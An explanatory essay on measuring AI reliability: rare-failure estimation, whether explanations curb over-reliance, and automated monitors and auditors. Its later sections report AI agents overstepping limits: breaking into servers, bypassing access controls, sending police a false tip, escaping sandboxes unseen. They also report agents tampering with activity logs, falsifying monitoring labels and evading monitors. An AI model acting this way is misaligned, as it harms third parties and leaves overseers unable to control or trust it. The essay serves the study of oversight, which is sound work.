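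Importance sampling makes some inputs more common in a test than in real use, then weights each failure to correct for the difference. If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test, a failure on it gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). It can be hard to know which inputs to make more common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the model itself to choose them. One of their methods calculates which input tokens push the model towards a particular output and makes those tokens more common. Another moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, spending more time on those that bring the model closer to that output.

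"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. The tests used very small language models and outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the output. Both importance-sampling methods did clearly better than ordinary sampling.

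Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to models' answers instead of their inputs. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity and collected that version's answers. They then reduced the weight of each harmful answer to match how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting. They could estimate a probability of harmful answers of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

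Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the test leaves out some kinds of failure. If the bank's model also misjudges people who are paid weekly, a test full of files in yen might contain few of those people, and the estimate would usually be too low. If one of their files did appear, it would count so heavily that the estimate might be far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore aims for an unsafe model that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar amount.

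*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes how to create an unsafe model by reversing the effect of safety training. The method compares the probabilities a model gives each possible next token before and after the training, then shifts them in the opposite direction, past their original values, until failures become common.

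Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a model trained to write code that compares two secret passwords without its running time revealing anything about them. A sample of two thousand answers typically contains no failures, which isn't enough to determine the failure rate. A developer who saw no failures before or after the training could not tell whether it had helped. When the researchers pushed the model far enough in the unsafe direction, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They used the token probabilities in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate would fall as they moved back towards the safe model, and so could extrapolate to its actual rate.

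In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000 using around 1,000 answers marked as right or wrong, while direct counting can require hundreds of thousands. It needs access to the model from before and after safety training, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial chatbot.

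Other methods avoid building an unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers from the original model, use its internal activity to estimate which unfinished ones are most likely to end in a failure, and repeatedly shift effort towards those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods that physicists and chemists developed to study very unlikely events.

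These methods could reduce the number of outputs people have to judge from millions to hundreds. But most estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. A developer who wanted a failure rate for the whole chatbot would have to combine the results over a representative sample of prompts, and might still miss a rare prompt on which the model nearly always fails. Producing failures on purpose can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. It may be safe to collect a chatbot's offensive answers, but not to let an agent attack real computers to find out how often it would.

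### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Importance sampling has to find at least one failure, or its estimate will be zero. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate a failure's probability from the model's internal activity, without an example of the failure. Their best method of this kind records the model's final internal activity on each sample input and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the failure. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

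The bank could do something similar by pairing every income with every set of debts from 1,000 real applicants, which would give a million imaginary applicants. This works if income and debts are unrelated. If people with high incomes tend to have large debts, many of the imaginary applicants will be unrealistic and the estimate may be wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this criticism of Wu and Hilton's method. Their method ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, but the parts may still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

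In Wu and Hilton's experiments, this approach beat ordinary sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling. They remain interested in it because some failures may be practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one could find an input that produces a chosen output. Anyone who knew what the function was could still estimate how often that output would occur by treating the outputs as random.

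A similar problem could arise with a model that behaves badly only after seeing some obscure sign that it is no longer being tested. Testers might never find the sign by searching, but they might still be able to tell from how the model works that the probability of bad behaviour is above zero. They would then be using their understanding of the model to estimate its reliability directly. So far, Wu and Hilton have tried this only on models with up to four layers, and only for failures that consist of a single token.

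## Whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a model

Most people who use a chatbot have to decide whether to act on a single answer without ever seeing an estimate of the chatbot's failure rate. The answer often comes with reasons, and many designers expect these to help. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for people who build AI products, calls explaining an AI's output "critical for building trust". It adds that explanations should help users know when to trust a prediction and when to use their own judgement.

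Researchers can test this by giving people an AI's advice, some of it wrong, and comparing what they do with and without an explanation. Few of the studies described so far did this. The students who saw why a classifier confused huskies with wolves, for example, only had to say whether they trusted it.

### Over-reliance and calibrated reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Under-reliance means rejecting answers that are right. A person's reliance is calibrated when they accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

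Suppose a clerk reviews 100 of the bank model's recommendations, of which 90 are right. She accepts 81 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so she makes 87 correct decisions and her over-reliance is 40%. After the bank adds explanations, she accepts 88 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones, so she makes 91 correct decisions but her over-reliance rises to 70%. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy just by making people agree more often with a model that is usually right, even if people get worse at noticing its mistakes.

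### Experiments with simpler models

Two large experiments from before the spread of chatbots found little evidence that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model. In the first, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions, but some also saw its formula, which added a fixed sum for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight.

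In the first of four trials, 1,250 people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment before they saw its answer. Those who could see the formula of a two-fact model guessed best. They had a large advantage, which works out at about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula, even though participants would on average have priced ordinary apartments better by accepting the model's prediction.

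The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the shortage of bedrooms. People who could see the formula could have spotted this mistake, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see it. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again when another 750 people did the task with prices typical of the whole United States, this time at about 0.3.

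Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later trial, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's errors better than before. In the last trial, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A loan clerk could similarly miss that an income is in yen because she is busy following the model's arithmetic.

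Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared explanations with the much simpler approach of showing how confident the AI was. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies the AI had usually been much more accurate than people, so anything that encouraged people to copy it would have looked helpful.

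On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the researchers also used LIME to highlight the words behind the answer, accuracy was 88%, not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

For beer reviews and logic questions, this overall result combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI misjudged book reviews that most people found easy, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed its obvious mistakes and learned to be wary.

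### Language models that explain their own answers

Chatbots now give reasons with most answers, even when nobody asks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, which might not reflect how a model had reached it.

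As in the earlier experiments, explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources had a better effect because they reduced reliance on wrong answers and still increased reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions and the researchers had not assigned them at random. If it holds, a newer chatbot that writes better could be more dangerous in one respect, because people might rely more on its wrong answers if the explanations no longer contradict themselves.

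Many models also show users their written reasoning, known as a reasoning trace, or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw traces or summaries often trusted wrong answers. The paper speculates that this is because a trace resembles the steps a human expert might write. Making traces more faithful might not help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even an accurate or faithful trace can make it hard for users to find an error or see how it affects the answer.

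Making people more sceptical does not necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool for questions about academic research that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants reported trusting the chatbot 0.44 standard deviations less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on the chatbot did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change, and several participants edited little because they were short of time.

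One recent result looks much more favourable. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another. Explanations written by a language model improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. However, people who copy an accurate model also become more accurate and confident, so these figures cannot show whether the volunteers had become better at recognising the model's mistakes.

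### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because reading an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers also showed some participants the AI's path through the maze, highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

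In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Checking whether the highlighted path hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that large.

The same information did not help when it was tedious to use. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In a separate study of 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. People seem to check the AI's work when the benefit is worth the effort.

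This suggests that an explanation helps people decide when to rely on a model if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out themselves. That fits Kim and colleagues' results, because a reader can open a source and see whether it supports the claim, whereas a fluent paragraph may offer nothing to check. It may also explain why the apartment formula did not help. The formula let people check the model's arithmetic, which was correct, but not whether a third bathroom was worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment.

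An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. A highlighted path proves that an exit is correct even if the AI found it by some other method, or guessed. The person has good reason to trust the answer but has learned little about the model. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. The refused applicant might receive a faithful account of how the bank's model weighed her debts and still be unable to check whether she would have repaid the loan.

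### What clinicians rely on

Doctors can be misled by an AI's advice even though they have the training to question it. Euronews (2024) reported an experiment in which doctors made diagnoses with help from an AI that gave either local or general explanations. When the AI was right, doctors given local explanations were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those given general ones. When the AI was wrong, doctors were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with general ones.

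Much of that fall may come from the wrong advice itself, since these figures do not include physicians who had advice without an explanation. Average accuracy is still a poor guide to calibration, because physicians with local explanations would do better on average as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time, even though they did slightly worse when it was wrong.

Other medical studies test whether explanations increase trust, not whether they help clinicians decide when to rely on a model. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one had unclear results. Higher trust is an improvement only if the clinicians had trusted the tool too little before.

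Clinicians do not seem to regard explanations as the main reason to trust a tool. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, reports a survey of 41 health workers in which clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. The respondents still wanted explanations to support their own work. They also trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with clinical decisions.

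Researchers who have observed AI in use in hospitals describe trust as something staff develop through their work. Anders Buch found that radiographers and radiologists at two Danish hospitals learned when to trust, question or override an AI's suggestions. The laboratory experiments try to measure this skill, but the staff developed it through daily practice with a tool used for one narrow task.

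Trust in hospitals also depends on who answers for a decision. *Holding AI to Account*, which draws on fieldwork in breast cancer screening and treatment planning, emphasises that clinicians are accountable to one another and to their organisation. A radiologist can ask a colleague to justify a reading and hold them responsible for it later. An AI has no job or reputation to lose if its explanation is wrong, even though the explanation may look like a colleague's justification.

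King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) reports that radiotherapy professionals were overwhelmingly positive about software that drafts outlines of the organs doctors need to protect from radiation. The software spared them routine work, and they remained responsible for correcting the outlines. This seems a suitable use of AI because a trained person can compare an outline with the scan and redraw any part that is wrong.

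### From one user to millions

Even if explanations enabled the clerk to accept every right recommendation and reject every wrong one, the model would still fail as often as before. The bank would not know how often unless it counted the rejections from all its branches, and that count would then be its evidence about the model's reliability. Explanations could also prevent wrong decisions only where somebody reviewed the model's output, and people have time to review very little of what a widely used model produces.

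Even a careful user sees too few answers to judge how reliable a model is for everyone. Someone who verifies 20 answers a day for a year and finds no failures has checked 7,300. By the rule of three, this suggests a failure rate below about one in 2,400, but only for the kinds of question that person asks.

The number of bad answers that people act on is roughly *N* × *p* × *o*, where *N* is the number of answers, *p* is the model's failure rate and *o* is over-reliance, the share of bad answers that users accept. Suppose a chatbot gives 2.5 billion answers a day, one in a thousand contains a serious error, and users accept 40% of those errors. They then accept a million serious errors a day. Even an explanation that halved over-reliance would leave half a million, and if one answer in a hundred contained a serious error, it would leave five million. Experiments on users can estimate only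 *o*, so someone still has to measure *p* to know the daily total.

Over-reliance may also be higher in real use than in these experiments. The advice on the mazes was wrong one time in five, and the AI misjudged about one review in six, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, spending a minute checking it is worthwhile only if catching an error would save more than a million minutes, or nearly two years. Most users would be right not to check, and so would accept the rare wrong answer.

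## Whether AI reviewers can check the outputs that people cannot

Most users would be right not to spend a minute checking an answer that is almost certainly correct, and no developer could hire enough people to check every answer. One proposal is to have automated monitors read everything and people read only what the monitors flag. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a flag can trigger a human review or an automated safeguard. The monitor is often a language model too, and AISI describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another.

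Unlike a small random sample, a monitor that reads every output could catch individual failures soon after they happen. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the model it checks. The bank could have a second model reread every refused application even if nobody knew how the first model reached its decisions.

### What a monitor can read

Some monitors check a model's outputs and actions, such as a chatbot's answers or the commands an agent runs. Harm comes from these outputs and actions, so the monitor does not have to rely on what the model writes about its own motives. But an action can look harmless when the monitor has no information about the action's purpose. For example, an agent that copies a customer database might be making a backup or stealing the data.

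Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes while it works, called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends checking the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

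Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, as the probes Nanda recommends do. A probe works even if the model writes nothing down, but somebody has to know which pattern to train it to recognise. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that buys a chatbot service usually doesn't have.

### Monitors already in use

OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its staff use them, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents attacked real people during one of its tests, and started monitoring its evaluations in real time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation work could resume by October.

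In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent ways to train small models out of faults such as deception. Monitors checked every piece of work before anyone could use it. One monitor read the code for each method to make sure the agent had not cheated, for example by training on the test questions. Another compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The second monitor directly checks whether an explanation is faithful, which is possible because code is much easier for a monitor to read than a neural network's weights.

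AI labour is also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each research agent, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. But checking every output can still be expensive. If each check costs a tenth of a cent, checking a billion outputs a day costs $1 million daily.

Developers can save money by running a simpler check first, as Anthropic did when it searched for break-ins by its models. The initial scan passed on only about 1.9% of the transcripts for Claude to read. A thousand people each reading one transcript a minute would still have needed 19 working days to read that 1.9%, and many transcripts would take far longer than a minute.

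It is harder to say how accurate monitors are in everyday use. AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose again that a chatbot produces a billion outputs a day, of which 1,000 are failures, and that a monitor catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless outputs. The monitor will flag 990 failures a day and about a million harmless outputs, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct.

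If a model fails at rate *p*, and a monitor catches a share *c* of those failures with a false-alarm rate of *f*, the share of flags that mark real failures is *pc*/(*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When failures are much rarer than false alarms, this is roughly *pc*/*f*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would therefore hardly change the share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would make it nearly ten times as large.

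This monitor would still be very useful. A thousand people, each checking 480 flags a day, could check about 48% of the flags and find about 475 failures a day. If they read outputs at random instead, together they would find about one failure every two days. But each person would see about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure, and might stop paying attention.

The table shows how the numbers change with a lower false-alarm rate or another monitor that rereads the flags. In the last two rows, the added monitor catches 90% of the failures that reach it.

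| Arrangement | Failures flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 990 | 1 million | 1 in 1,011 | 2,085 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 990 | 100,000 | 1 in 102 | 210 |
| False-alarm rate of one in a million | 990 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 | about 4 |
| 0.1%, then a monitor that wrongly keeps 1% of false alarms | 891 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 23 |
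| 0.1%, then a monitor that wrongly keeps half of false alarms | 891 | 500,000 | 1 in 562 | 1,044 |

Adding a second monitor cuts the number of people needed from 2,085 to 23 if it filters out most of the false alarms, but another 99 failures are missed. If the same harmless outputs tend to trigger false alarms from both monitors, the second one saves much less work and the same number of failures are still missed. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms on ordinary messages may still raise many on messages that another monitor has flagged, because those are the most likely to look suspicious.

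False alarms matter even more if a flag automatically blocks an output. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block about a million good answers each day to stop 990 bad ones. That would be worthwhile if the bad answers helped people make weapons, but not if they contained wrong dates.

### When the monitor relies on the model's own explanation

A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning needs the model to describe its own actions faithfully. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the model's actions when the monitor was not shown the reasoning.

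Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three ways to test how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives examples of each:

- Researchers give a model a hint about the answer to an exam question, and a monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced it.
- A monitor has to identify the theorems a model used to solve a mathematical problem.
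- A model receives a task with essential information missing, and a monitor has to predict whether it will admit this or pretend to have finished.

The hint test is a practical test of faithfulness because the researchers know what they changed and can check whether the model's reasoning reveals it.

Training could make written reasoning less faithful. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways the reasoning might stop being useful to monitors. For example, developers might accidentally let it affect a model's training scores. Suppose a model's score drops whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training rewards both.

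Someone who judged the model by its reasoning might then think the penalty had worked, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before. Amodei is wary of training models on interpretability results for much the same reason.

The paper also notes that even without such accidents, training that grades only the final answer could make the reasoning harder to monitor, because the same model writes both.

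### Reasoning that is no longer written down

A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps gives the monitor less to read. To measure this ability, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve only problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

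In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it down. Developers use perplexity to measure progress during pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. It is calculated as exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and *n* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

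This is discouraging because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers improve their models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and urges every frontier developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done. Some design changes also help a model reason unseen. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything.

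A model might also write out its reasoning but omit what a monitor would look for. This seemed unlikely in early 2026. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* describes a test of whether models could follow rules about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 2.7% of the time when they applied to its reasoning and 61.9% of the time when they applied to its final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published that March, treated the result as reassuring.

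By December the evidence was less reassuring. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving things out when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and did not measure how often models leave things out in real use. The two studies involving OpenAI also differ on the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The earlier study found that more reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, while Wang and colleagues found that it can increase that control.

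More control does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control with ease of monitoring across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test. OpenAI likewise calls control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

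Reading only the actions is not a complete substitute. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that an agent is supposed to stay inside, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try, which were 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

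AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their written reasoning in those cases was transparent. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reports that researchers see no sign of these trends reversing by themselves.

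Long reasoning is not a guarantee either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about the steps a model took from questions about why it gave an answer. A model might have to write out a long calculation to get it right, but not why it chose that calculation. The bank's model might show every step of its arithmetic on an applicant's debts without mentioning that her postcode had made it look for a reason to refuse.

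### Counting what a monitor misses

Developers can measure false alarms fairly easily, because people only have to check what the monitor flags. Misses are much harder to count because they are among the outputs that nobody reads.

In the example with a billion outputs, the monitor misses ten failures a day among about 999 million unflagged outputs, or roughly one in 100 million. A thousand people reading unflagged outputs at random would take about 208 days, on average, to find one. They could rule out that the monitor missed half of all failures in less than two weeks. At that rate, about one unflagged output in two million would be a failure, so by the rule of three they would need to read six million without finding one. Showing that the monitor missed no more than 1% of failures would take about 1.7 years.

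Comparing two monitors is quicker. Suppose one finds 900 failures, the other finds 800, and 720 failures are on both lists. The second monitor has found 80% of the failures the first found. If it also finds 80% of all failures, there must be about 1,000, and the two monitors together have missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release some fish, then count how many marked ones are in the next catch.

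The calculation assumes that the monitors miss failures independently. If there are another 1,000 failures of a kind that neither monitor can recognise, the estimate will still be 1,000 when the true total is 2,000. The developer could therefore be most confident in the monitors when both miss the same kinds of failure.

Developers test an AI monitor by planting failures and counting how many it catches, but the result depends heavily on what they plant. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study in which the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of sabotage attempts, depending on how the researchers had prepared them. An accidental failure may be easier to catch than deliberate sabotage because it isn't designed to avoid the monitor, but it may also be of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

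### How Anthropic's unintended actions came to light

Real incidents test a monitor on failures that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such incidents. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins.

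The sensitive form was a police tip line. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description. The tip was dated 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

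The harm was small because the police had treated the tip as spam and not passed it on for investigation, but no monitor at Anthropic had stopped the model from sending it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A review months later can help a developer fix every copy of a model, but it cannot undo what one copy has already done, so monitors meant to prevent harm have to work before the action takes effect.

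The model's instructions may also have made this failure harder to catch. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only whether the model had followed those rules might have let the tip through. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

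### When the reviewer resembles the model

If the bank used a second copy of its model as a reviewer, the copy would ignore currencies too. The two might agree 99.9% of the time because they have the same weights, and the bank might mistake their agreement for evidence that the model is accurate.

Developers use closely related models as reviewers. Chen and colleagues' research agents and the monitor that approved their code were all Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, Claude read transcripts of other Claude models. Neither arrangement is as bad as the bank's, because the reviewer does a different job from the model it checks. It can be easier to notice that a program uses forbidden data than to invent a good training method. But if the model does not recognise that something is wrong, a reviewer with the same weights may not either.

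A reviewer might also fail on purpose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between monitor and model among the ways monitoring can fail, along with the monitor simply being too weak. Anthropic has announced case studies from the summer of 2026 in which frontier models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying labels used in AI monitoring. Developers who relied on such labels to train or test a monitor could end up with a bad monitor that scores well.

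One response is to use reviewers from different companies. *Petri*, a web page about Anthropic's automated auditing tool, says that when auditors tested Claude Mythos Preview, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored every transcript. This should reduce the blind spots that all the reviewers share, but it cannot eliminate them, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. Averaging the scores can also hide a useful disagreement. If one reviewer gives a transcript 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour and the other two give it 1, the average is under 4, even though the first reviewer may be the only one that detected the problem.

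### Automated auditors

An auditor tries to make a model do something wrong in a test, rather than waiting for it to happen as a monitor does. People used to do most of this by hand, building an imaginary workplace, running the model in it, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. Anthropic designed Petri to automate much of this. A person writes a short instruction on what to investigate, and an auditor model invents the setting, plays the users and simulates the tools. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

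In Petri's first published trial, 111 such instructions drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse across 14 frontier models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

An automated auditor can try far more conversations than a human one, but people still choose most of what it looks for. Anthropic's audits, for example, included no exercise like the ones in which its models broke into real systems. Models can also often tell that Petri, an automated auditor, is testing them. An add-on called Dish tries to prevent this by running the audit with the instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that people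 outside the company will see its results as neutral.

Automated auditors may be most useful alongside people. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Because they worked as a team, the result does not show which was the better auditor.

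Five models are also too few to establish an error rate. A team that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and a team that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would clear both harmless ones a quarter of the time. The researchers trained the saboteurs to do damage but not to conceal it, so a model that hid its sabotage could be much harder to catch.
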